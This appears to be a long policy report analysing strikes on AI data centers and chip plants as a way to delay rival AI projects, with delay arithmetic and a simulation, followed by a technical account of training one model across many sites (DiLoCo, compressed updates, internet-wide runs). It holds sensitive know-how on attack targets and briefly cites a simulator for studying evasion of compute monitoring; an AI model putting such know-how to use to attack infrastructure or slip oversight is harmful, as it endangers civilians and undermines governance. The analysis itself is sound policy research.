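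The boldest estimate of data centers' vulnerability comes from the Gladstone AI report by Harris and Harris. According to Perrigo's article in TIME, the report describes an attack that could cost as little as $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. At those prices, each dollar spent would disable $100,000 worth of data center. The public version withholds the details, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

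The Gulf strikes make the duration in Gladstone's claim more believable, since Amazon still couldn't restore several zones after six months. They don't confirm the whole claim, because Iran hit the region repeatedly and the war slowed repairs. The biggest training sites are also much larger than Gladstone's example. Colossus 2 has cost about 18 times as much and contains many thousands of machines, so damage that closed a small data center might idle only part of it.

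Distance protects American sites better than it protected the UAE, which lies just across the Gulf from Iran, but not completely. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on trucks and hit bombers at air bases thousands of kilometers from the front.

Iran hit the data centers with drones and took credit, nearly the opposite of the covert intrusions that Help Net Security described in its account of the University of Maryland and Sandia model. An intrusion would avoid the diplomatic consequences of an open strike as long as it stayed secret, but it would cut off the same customers.

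### Whether civilian use protects a site

Iran attacked Amazon's data centers even though civilians used them. Civilian customers should discourage an attack, since they add victims, involve foreign governments and create legal problems. Iran justified its choice of commercial sites by their alleged military use. Their American ownership might have deterred another attacker, but it seems to have been part of the appeal for Iran.

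Iran is a poor guide to how China or the United States would behave, however. It was already under heavy bombing and had little goodwill left to lose in Washington. A government in peacetime would be risking its trade, alliances and own data centers. The Gulf strikes suggest that civilian use offers little protection once a war has begun, but they provide little evidence on the more important question of whether it would keep a peacetime government from starting one.

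Commercial use also makes sites easier to find, because a company that rents out servers has to attract customers, apply for permits and satisfy investors. Syria's reactor had no customers to attract, so Syria could disguise it as an ordinary building.

Customers pay for the rebuilding, since the attacker probably won't and ordinary property insurance usually excludes war damage. In 1923, a tribunal refused compensation to the Cuba Submarine Telegraph Company, a British firm whose cables the United States had cut during its 1898 war with Spain (Abuwasel 2026, *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*).

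Amazon can afford the loss. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and that Amazon plans to spend $220 billion this year, mostly on new infrastructure. At that rate, Amazon spends the whole cost of Stargate UAE in about seven weeks:

30 ÷ 220 × 365 ≈ 50 days

Buying new chips takes time because other buyers are competing for them, and a national program may not rebuild as fast as one rich company. Even so, few nuclear programs have had anything like this much income. Iran had to replace its centrifuges under sanctions and out of a government budget.

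If an attack destroyed a developer's training site, the developer could move the project to chips that serve paying users elsewhere, and those users would lose service in places that weren't attacked. Amazon's Gulf customers found room in other regions, but on the first day Amazon warned of longer waits for servers in the UAE's undamaged zones. Finding 100,000 chips at short notice would be much harder, and a government that wanted the project to continue might have to order companies to hand them over.

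## How long destroying a rival's chips would delay it

The United States and Israel had studied Iran's nuclear sites for years before bombing them in June 2025, yet their officials disagreed about how far the bombing had set Iran back. A preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, responded that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In early July the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, estimated one to two years. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said "many years", and Donald Trump said the program was "obliterated".

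The estimates differ partly because they measure how long different tasks would take. Building a new underground enrichment plant takes years, but a government that only wants one bomb may not need the plant if it still has its most enriched uranium and some spare centrifuges. Politics probably widened the gap too, since Trump had announced the result before anyone could inspect the damage. That November, Rafael Grossi of the IAEA said the strikes had delayed Iran "considerably" but that a country with enough knowledge and technology can rebuild, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*.

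Later evidence has not settled the question, because Iran stopped letting inspectors see the sites that mattered. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the attack. As of its November 13, 2026 report, the IAEA could not verify the location or condition of Iran's roughly 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, or the whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* adds that inspectors got into the Bushehr power plant in September but nowhere else. The United States is offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests its own intelligence has gaps.

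One of those gaps, a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, could change the whole estimate. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA about the plant on June 12, 2025. Inspectors were due to see it the next day, but the bombing began that morning, and no inspector has ever been inside. Diplomats suspect that the plant is in the tunnels where Iran also stores uranium enriched to 60 percent. The delay may have been short if the plant contains working centrifuges, but the longer estimates look more plausible if it was an empty hall.

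The attackers did not rely on those higher estimates for long. They went to war with Iran again eight months later and struck nuclear facilities in that war too.

### Why growth shortens a delay

Iran's nuclear program grew unevenly and under sanctions. The stock of AI chips, by contrast, has been growing so fast that most of the chips a country will own in two years have not been made yet, so an attack today could not destroy them.

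Suppose a country owns 100,000 AI chips and doubles its stock every ten months. An attack destroys 90,000 of them, leaving it with 10,000, the number it had 33 months earlier. But the chips it has ordered keep arriving. Over the next ten months it receives another 100,000, so it has 110,000 instead of 200,000 and is 8.6 months behind its old path. After 20 months it has 310,000 instead of 400,000 and is 3.7 months behind.

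The general formula for the lag L, in months, is:

L = −T × log<sub>2</sub>(1 − f × 2<sup>−t/T</sup>)

Here T is the time the chip stock takes to double, f is the share of chips the attack destroys, and t is the number of months since the attack. The formula comes from working out when the victim would have had its current number of chips without the attack.

Destroying even more chips hardly helps the attacker. If the attack in this example had destroyed every chip, the victim would be ten months behind after ten months and 4.2 months behind after 20. Destroying the last 10 percent, which is presumably the hardest to find, adds about two weeks to the delay at 20 months.

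Ten months is a slightly cautious choice for T. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, or doubled about every seven and a half months. At that rate, losing 90 percent of its chips would leave the victim 4.8 months behind after ten months and 1.7 months behind after 20. But growth may be slowing. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

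The formula assumes that replacement chips arrive on schedule and that the victim has somewhere to install them. If the victim had planned to put some of them in buildings that the attack destroyed, it would first need new buildings, power and cooling.

It also measures chips rather than AI capability. The attack doesn't erase algorithms, finished models or lessons from past experiments. AI development depends both on all the computing a country has ever done and on having a huge number of chips working together now. If only total computing mattered, the victim in the example would never be more than about six months behind, because everything it computed before the attack would still count. If only current chips mattered, it would be delayed the full 33 months.

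### A simulation of strikes

A simulation published in 2026 adds software progress, chip plants and the victim's response to this kind of arithmetic. Oscar Delaney, whose estimate of MAIM's chances appears above, mentored its author. The author notes that the work predates the views of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, and does not represent them.

The simulation starts from a target for effective compute, which is the compute used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method halves the work needed for a given result, each chip counts double. The targets correspond to two milestones defined by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One is an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, and the other is superintelligence. The simulation then projects how many chips the United States and China will have. Global growth comes from a forecast by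 Romeo Dean, and the split between countries comes mostly from Epoch AI's data. China's share of the world's compute starts at about 14 percent and falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack, because the simulation assumes that importing, smuggling and renting foreign chips will become harder.

The projection uses an AI Futures Project model of software progress, in which more compute speeds up the development of better algorithms. The author removes chips from the projection and measures how much later the victim reaches each milestone.

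The attacks fall into three classes. Minimal strikes hit either the largest data centers or the chip plants. Medium strikes hit both. Maximal strikes destroy 90 percent of the victim's compute and then 90 percent of whatever the victim adds each month.

The formula helps show why these differ so much. The table shows only the delay in chips, meaning how many months the victim's stock would be behind its old path if it had been doubling every ten months. These figures are not the simulation's results.

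| What happens | At once | After 10 months | After 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack destroys 90% of installed chips | 33 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| Same attack, and deliveries of new chips fall by half | 33 | 17 | 13 |
| No new chips arrive, installed chips survive | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Attack destroys 90% of installed chips and no new ones arrive | 33 | 43 | 53 |
| Attack destroys 90% now and 90% of every later delivery | 33 | 33 | 33 |

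In the simulation, attacking only the largest data centers did little to delay superintelligence, even when the attack destroyed 90 percent of the country's compute, because new chips soon added far more compute than had been lost. Attacking only the chip plants produced a peak delay almost ten times as long, but only when the attack came early, before the victim had installed most of the chips it needed.

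Combining the two did not raise the peak delay much, but it kept an attack effective until later in AI development, because a country that has lost its installed chips depends more on future ones. Continued destruction worked far better than any single wave.

The author roughly estimates that extensive attacks would delay a rival by one to five years. In the scenarios where the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, the delay never exceeded three years. Such attacks would delay a rival's project without preventing it, which is about what Hendrycks and Khoja hoped for. The delay would also meet Delaney's six-month threshold, but it would not support a standoff meant to last for decades, as mutual assured destruction has.

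Reaching even this range would take attacks on at least several dozen sites. In September 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 86 data center sites worldwide, many of them in the United States. The 86 sites together held an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute, or about half a percent each on average. Destroying 90 percent of American compute would therefore probably take a large campaign against considerably more than a few dozen sites, unless the untracked compute is unusually concentrated.

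### The chip plants

Attacking chip plants instead would require hitting fewer targets. The simulation's author counts fewer than ten leading plants that make or package advanced chips, and thinks destroying them would remove more than 90 percent of future AI compute for years.

Advanced chip production is concentrated in a few companies. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the market for the memory these chips need, a market that had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s. TSMC also does the most widely used form of advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor on one base.

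A new chip plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Much of that time is spent on clean rooms, which have to be cleaner than an operating theater because one speck of dust can ruin a chip. Even customers with plenty of money can't speed this up. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that demand was about three times what the company could make. Its capacity for the newest generation of chips is booked through 2028, and so is a planned plant in Arizona where construction hasn't started.

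The chip plants therefore fit the definition of a chokepoint better than Iran's centrifuges did. Iran had thousands of spare centrifuges when Stuxnet broke about a thousand, but the AI industry has no replacement for TSMC.

A government could offset some of the loss by ordering the surviving plants to make only AI chips. Smartphones have historically used much more of the most advanced capacity than AI has, and CNAS describes how AI companies grew for years by outbidding phone makers for production slots. TSMC is also already making advanced chips at its first Arizona plant and plans five more plants there as part of a $165 billion investment, so an attacker in 2030 might need to strike plants on two continents.

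The same concentration makes an attack on the plants indiscriminate. Carmakers lost an estimated $210 billion in 2021 because of a chip shortage caused by a pandemic and bad forecasting, and many of the chips they lacked cost only a few dollars. The loss of TSMC would hurt nearly everyone who buys electronics, including the attacker. China would lose foreign chips that its own AI developers depend on. The United States would lose the company that makes most of its AI chips, so its only sensible target of this kind is China's SMIC, a much weaker manufacturer.

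### Pooling what survives

The victim can also reallocate its surviving chips. In the simulation, a government gives 90% of the country's remaining compute to the leading AI developer and has that developer stop serving customers. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike.

A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose the leading developer uses 10 percent of the country's AI compute and spends 37 percent of that on customers, the simulation's starting figure. Its research gets 6.3 percent of the national total. An attack then destroys 90 percent of all the country's compute, leaving 10 percent, and the government hands nine-tenths of that to the developer:

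0.9 × 10 = 9 percent

The developer now has more compute for research than before the attack. If customers had been using only 9 percent of its chips, a figure the simulation reaches later, the developer would have almost exactly as much research compute as before, and everyone else in the country would have lost nearly all their AI services.

Pooling helps even more if the attack hits only the plants, because every installed chip survives. The developer in the example would go from 10 percent of national compute to 90 percent. The simulation's author warns that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI could instead speed up the leading American project.

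This is plausible in the United States because a government would only need to give orders to a handful of firms. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI already gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon. The developers therefore know these systems.

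But the reserve may shrink. Epoch finds that the top developers do not use most of the world's AI compute today, but OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold. If those rates continued, OpenAI's share would rise by a third every year. A developer that already used half of the country's compute would gain little from taking the rest.

Pooling chips would be harder in practice than in a model. The chips come from different makers, need different software and sit in many places, so they may be hard to use for one large training run. American law lets the president put defense orders ahead of commercial ones, but companies would surely go to court if he tried to requisition nine-tenths of cloud computing capacity. China's government would meet less resistance but would also have fewer chips to collect.

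### Software, money and Chinese chips

The delay depends heavily on how much AI research needs chips. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, also estimates that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. If that trend continued regardless of the attack, and the stock of chips doubled every ten months, effective compute would double about every 4.4 months. Losing 90 percent of the chips would then set the rival back about 15 months at first instead of 33.

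The loss matters even less if AI takes over AI research and software progress speeds up enormously. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives one researcher's median guess that effective compute would grow by a factor of about a million in the first year after that happened. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organization.) A tenfold loss of chips would then cost two months:

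12 months ÷ 6 tenfold steps = 2 months per step

But this assumes that research would continue at full speed with a tenth of the chips, which it wouldn't, because the AI researchers would run on those chips too. If research slowed in proportion to the number of chips, the same year of progress would take ten years. If it slowed only with the square root of that number, a common way to model diminishing returns, it would take a little over three. Replacement chips would shorten all of these times. The range from two months to ten years comes almost entirely from the unmeasured relationship between research speed and the number of chips, and the simulation's ceiling of three years depends on the AI Futures Project's assumption about that relationship.

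The assumption of an intelligence explosion is also the reason to attack. If software progress does not accelerate that way, an attack would delay the victim longer than it does in the simulation, but the victim would also be less likely to gain a decisive lead.

A loss of funding could make the delay longer. The author assumes that the victim pays whatever it takes to keep building on schedule, but concedes that investors and insurers dislike putting billions of dollars into targets for attack. Five large American technology companies plan to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI, according to CNAS. If an attack scared off half of the money for new chips, the victim in the table would still be 13 months behind after 20 months, instead of 3.7 months behind.

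Chipmakers' caution might then prolong the damage. TSMC and the main memory makers cut their investment in 2023 and 2024, and CNAS traces much of the 2026 shortage to those cuts. Wei has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. If customers canceled orders after an attack, the chipmakers would probably stop building plants, and the resulting shortage would appear years later.

A government could step in, and the simulation's author expects it would if it thought AI was worth fighting over. Amazon kept up its spending after Iran hit its Gulf data centers, but those were a small part of its business, so its response is weak evidence of how investors would react to losing most of a country's compute.

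The estimate of China's chips is probably the least certain input. The simulation's 14 percent draws on two articles. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip China has obtained by any route, and a companion article works backward from what Chinese models need for training and for serving users. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, a share that has been falling. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and so use without owning, may explain some of the difference.

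China would also find lost chips harder to replace. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Smuggling helps China get more chips, though nobody knows exactly how many. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

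If China's stock doubled every 20 months instead of every ten, losing 90 percent of it would leave China, 20 months later, about 17 months behind where it would otherwise have been. So the same attack would delay China for much longer than the United States. This is awkward for MAIM, because the country that is behind has the strongest motive to attack. On these numbers, China could delay the United States only briefly and would risk a counterattack that hurt it more, while the United States could impose a long delay on a rival it was already beating.

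### What the time is good for

A delay helps an attacker only if something useful happens during it. The attacker might catch up or negotiate limits, or researchers might learn how to control superintelligence. The simulation's author thinks bombing would spoil most of these, because the victim would trust the attacker less, put its AI work under military control and move it to protected sites.

Iran behaved much like this after it was attacked in June 2025, hiding its remaining assets and ending the monitoring that had let its enemies see what it was doing. Iraq did something similar after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid pushed Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more determined weapons program. Outsiders learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War.

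An attacker that kept destroying new data centers could in principle delay a rival much longer, but it would have to find them and stay at war. It is hard to imagine an attacker sustaining such a campaign against a nuclear power for more than a few weeks.

### The best time to strike

Striking chip plants works best when most of the chips that matter have yet to be made. If a country's stock doubles every ten months, 81 percent of the chips it will have in two years do not exist yet, and an attack that stopped production for two years would keep all of them from being made. If superintelligence were only six months away, the same attack would prevent only 34 percent of the chips the country would otherwise have by then.

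Evidence that a project is dangerous grows stronger as the delay an attack would cause gets shorter. Two years ahead, a government would have forecasts, benchmark scores and intelligence reports about what a company hopes to do, and its advisers would disagree about all of them. Six months ahead, it might have a spy's account of AI systems running most of the company's research. The simulation suggests that by then the government would have to choose between attacking dozens of data centers and accepting a short delay.

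Israel faced a milder version of this problem in Syria, where it bombed a hidden reactor before anyone could prove that there was a weapons program. But it had photographs from inside the reactor, and the bombing harmed no country besides Syria.

A chip plant in Taiwan offers no such evidence. It makes processors for phones, cars and data centers, and nothing about the building would show that one customer will use its chips for an intelligence recursion two years later. A government that bombed it at the most effective moment would be starting a war over a forecast, and it would struggle to persuade anyone else, or even its own generals, that the forecast was right.

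## How one model is trained across many sites

If a government pooled its surviving chips after an attack, they would be spread across many buildings. It could train one model on all of them only if the buildings could exchange data fast enough. Google and OpenAI have already trained models across several sites, though people in the field long assumed that a large pretraining run needs one large site. Newer methods need far less data traffic between sites.

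### Why the chips usually sit together

At each step of pretraining, the chips process one batch of text and calculate a small change to every weight, and the list of these changes is called the gradient. A batch is far too big for one chip, so developers use a method called data parallelism. They load copies of the model onto many groups of chips, give each group a share of the batch, and average the groups' gradients. Every copy then makes the same change to its weights, and the next step begins. A long run takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

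A frontier model is also too big for one chip, so each group of chips must split its copy of the model. It can give different layers to different chips (pipeline parallelism) or divide single calculations between them (tensor parallelism). This creates even more traffic between chips, so the chips in a group are normally kept in one building.

Averaging gradients at every step is far too slow over a home internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model that took about 235,000 steps to train. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each gradient exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. Standard links in a modern data center carry at least 400 gigabits per second, more than 6,000 times as much.

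### Exchanging updates less often

One way around this is to let each site train alone for a while. Local SGD does this with stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting weights batch by batch. It keeps a copy of the model at each site, trains every copy for H steps and then averages them, which cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of H. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces a close relative, federated averaging, to the need to train on data that had to stay on people's own devices.

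At Google DeepMind, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the idea to language models. The name is short for distributed low-communication training. Suppose M sites start a round with the same weights, θ<sub>old</sub>. Site m trains on its own share of the data for H steps, which moves its copy to θ<sub>m</sub>. It sends the difference, and the sites average all the differences:

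Δ = (1/M) × Σ<sub>m</sub> (θ<sub>old</sub> − θ<sub>m</sub>)

If the sites simply subtracted Δ from the old weights, they would get the average of their copies. DiLoCo instead treats Δ as a kind of gradient and adds momentum, a running total v of earlier updates:

v<sub>new</sub> = μ × v<sub>old</sub> + Δ

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>old</sub> − η × (Δ + μ × v<sub>new</sub>)

Here μ sets how much earlier updates carry over, and η sets the step size. Every site then loads θ<sub>new</sub> and starts the next round.

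For example, a single weight might start a round at 1.00 and end at 0.80 at one site and 0.90 at another. The differences are 0.20 and 0.10, which average 0.15, so plain averaging would set the weight to 0.85. If the weight had also been falling in earlier rounds, momentum would tend to push it below 0.85.

Douillard and colleagues found that eight workers using DiLoCo did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. However, the models were tiny, with 60 million to 400 million parameters, and were trained on no more than eight chips, according to *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026).

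The saving has a cost, because copies that train separately drift apart. Rahman compares this to two hikers' valleys with a hill between them: two copies can each find a good set of weights, while the average of the two lands on the hill. More copies make it worse. Epoch AI reads a 2025 set of scaling experiments as showing that going from one site to eight wastes as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase cost the same, 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a central run:

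1.5<sup>log<sub>8</sub>(10,000)</sup> ≈ 1.5<sup>4.4</sup> ≈ 6

Nobody has tested training across anything near 10,000 sites. Drift seems to harm larger models less, which would help a developer with a few big data centers much more than a crowd of volunteers with small machines.

### Sending less at each exchange

With DiLoCo, sites communicate less often, but each exchange still involves the whole model. Streaming DiLoCo (Douillard et al., 2025) cuts the model into fragments and synchronizes them one after another, so traffic is steady rather than bursty. Training continues while a fragment is in transit.

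Developers can also shrink the updates by storing each number in fewer bits (quantization) or sending only the largest changes (sparsification). Both make the update less accurate, so a site usually uses error feedback, which means it saves what it left out and adds it to the next update.

The team behind Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, went furthest with this in a large run. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divide the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and send only the 64 largest from each. Each of those takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block. The original numbers took 32 bits each, so the saving is:

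(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146 times

To see why this matters, take a model with 160 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes. The full set is 320 gigabytes, or 2.56 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, one exchange takes:

2.56 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>8</sup> = 25,600 seconds, or about 7 hours

The exchange takes 171 seconds if the site compresses the update by a factor of 150, the default in Rahman's simulator for studying evasion of monitoring.

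That is a little optimistic because Covenant's saving is measured against four bytes per number. Starting from two bytes, the same method would shrink the data only about 73-fold, and the exchange would take nearly six minutes. Upload speeds are often lower too. Each site must also collect the other sites' updates, which takes longer with this kind of compression as the number of sites grows. But a few minutes is tolerable if the sites train for 20 minutes or more between exchanges, and streaming can avoid much of the wait.

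### Keeping going when a site stalls

Streaming DiLoCo still requires the sites to stay in step, so one that stalls can hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, April 2026) removes that requirement. Each site, or learner, trains continuously at its own speed. A separate program, the syncer, keeps the master copy of the model on ordinary processors. When a fragment of the model is due for an update, the syncer collects it from whichever learners have reported, combines the versions and sends the result back. Each learner then overwrites its copy of that fragment and continues training.

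The syncer weights each learner by the amount of text it has processed since its last update, multiplied by the amount it processed per step. If two learners process the same amount of text, one in 20 steps and the other in 25, the first gets 25 percent more weight. An offline learner gets a weight of zero.

The syncer can act on a report from a single learner, but the model performed worse when it did so without waiting for the others. On a mix of two generations of Google's chips that run at different speeds, a model trained this way averaged 25.7 percent on image tasks, compared with 37.6 percent when the syncer waited for all eight learners. Adding a short grace period for late reports raised the average to 37.0 percent without leaving any chips idle.

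The researchers also simulated hardware failures. They assumed that each chip fails about once a year, so in a system of 1.2 million chips something breaks every 26 seconds:

31.5 million seconds ÷ 1.2 million chips ≈ 26 seconds

With eight learners, the system still did useful work 88 percent of the time. Ordinary data parallelism managed 58 percent if it could drop broken hardware and continue with the rest, and 27 percent if it couldn't. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), shows only the lower figure for the older method. The real experiments used thousands of chips, and the simulated failures were random, which is a fair model of worn-out hardware.

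Douillard reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and that training was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed. Gemma 4 models trained with the new method averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for those trained conventionally. These are Google's own results, on models far below frontier size.

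Other researchers are still working on the remaining weak points. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) drops the requirement that all copies match exactly after each round and tries only to keep the differences small. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* looks for better ways to combine the copies than averaging them.

### One owner or many

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed from decentralized training by who controls the run, though people in policy debates often use the terms interchangeably. In distributed training, one developer coordinates several data centers, as with GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many separate owners contribute machines over the internet without a central coordinator, as with INTELLECT-1, a model from the startup Prime Intellect. Some sources use the terms differently, including Epoch AI,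 which describes one company's linked data centers as decentralized.

Decentralized training and training across one developer's sites share some technical methods, but a developer that owns its sites can choose their locations, install identical chips and lay fiber between them. A decentralized project has to accept whatever machines people offer, check that those machines did the work and cope when they drop out. Kryś and colleagues note that no training system was fully decentralized by 2025.

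### Developers' linked data centers

Google trained its first Gemini model across several sites, according to *Multicluster training*, an online collection of companies' statements. It organized its chips into sets of 4,096, gave each set a copy of the model and synchronously averaged the gradients across sites. OpenAI has confirmed that it used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5. Neither company has published the distances involved. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes three Google sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha about 15 miles from each other, and a fourth about 50 miles away. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

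Microsoft is also building networks to connect distant data centers. Scott Guthrie, who runs its cloud business, said in 2025 that Microsoft could join data centers around the world into one AI supercomputer over a network carrying up to 400 terabits per second, but he did not name a model trained that way. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told Transformer for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion. Microsoft's individual sites are growing too. Its Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

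The most detailed public plan for a very large distributed run is a hypothetical one in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025). It places data centers beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The data centers would draw 10 gigawatts in total, hold about 3.7 million chips, and be connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. They could complete a training run of 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in about 100 days. That is 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knew of at the time.

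The plan doesn't use DiLoCo. The sites exchange gradients at every step, as they would inside one building, so the question is whether the network can keep up. Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters, a training set of 2,000 trillion tokens (fragments of words) and batches of 1.1 billion tokens:

2,000 trillion ÷ 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million steps

For the run to finish in 100 days, each step can take about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows another quarter of a second for the exchange between sites, which would lengthen the run by at most about five days.

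Distance uses up little of that quarter second. Light in fiber needs 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 kilometers. Sending the gradients takes longer. At 16 bits per parameter, over links of 6 petabits (6 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits) per second:

72 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 16 ÷ (6 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 0.19 seconds

The total is about 0.22 seconds. Each link would carry 30 times as much as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, and 15 times what Guthrie advertised for Microsoft's whole network. Yet the fiber and switches would cost only about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and roughly $150 billion for the servers.

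A smaller model would need much less bandwidth. If Microsoft could use its full 400 terabits per second on every link, the same schedule would suit a model of about 5 trillion parameters. When Epoch AI wrote the plan, the largest model whose training details it knew had 2 trillion parameters.

### Runs over the public internet

Decentralized runs are far smaller. INTELLECT-1, from 2024, had 10 billion parameters and used up to 14 groups of eight H100 chips on several continents. The groups trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then synchronized for about eight minutes. Photon, another project, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters at up to five sites on different continents, with one or two H100s at each.

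Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, is much larger, and Lidin and colleagues describe it as the biggest collaborative run of its kind. Anyone with hardware comparable to a server of eight Nvidia B200 data-center chips could join without approval. Up to 20 contributors took part in each round and at least 70 over the whole run, and the chips spent about 94.5 percent of their time computing.

The project had to guard against contributors who sent useless or copied updates to earn its cryptocurrency rewards. A validator program checked whether updates improved the model's predictions on small samples of text. It also detected contributors who had skipped their assigned data, since a genuine update should help most on the text used to produce it. The updates passed through storage run by the American company Cloudflare, so a run that anyone may join can still depend on a few shared services.

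The table compares these runs with models trained in single clusters. Lidin and colleagues tested all six models the same way, without giving them worked examples. The compute column uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per training token.

| Model | Where it trained | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | School science (ARC-Challenge) | Exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
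| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 6.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 44.8% | 32.7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | One cluster | 7 billion | 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 45.1% | 41.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 31.1% | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 56.8% | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 53.8% | 65.5% |
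| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 57.4% | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B roughly matches LLaMA-2 and K2, two conventional models of its size, although LLaMA-2 trained on nearly twice as much text. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, however, and Covenant had better training data to choose from, which probably explains some of its performance. Covenant's chat version scored lower than K2's on grade-school math problems, 63.9 percent against 79.0, but higher on harder competition problems.

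Consilience did no better than guessing on the exam questions, which offer four answers each. INTELLECT-1 looks weak for its size but reasonable for its compute. Epoch AI rates it about level with a small conventional model trained with similar compute at around the same time. These runs show that training over the internet works, but they don't show exactly how much quality is lost, because the models also differ in data and design.

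Decentralized training runs still use far less compute than those of the leading developers. GPT-5 took nearly 140 times as much as Covenant-72B. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that decentralized projects can gather enough chips.

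Two precedents suggest roughly how much computing power a project could gather from many separate contributors at most. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days, which is roughly the scale of GPT-4. The machines that run Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, which would pay for a gigawatt-scale AI site, but people run them to earn money, and AI projects would have to offer contributors something similar.

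### The phases that spread most easily

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pretraining does. Most of the chip time goes into generating the model's attempts at problems, and each machine can do this independently. An attempt 10,000 tokens long is about 40 kilobytes of text, whereas the 160-billion-parameter model above is 320 gigabytes, eight million times as much.

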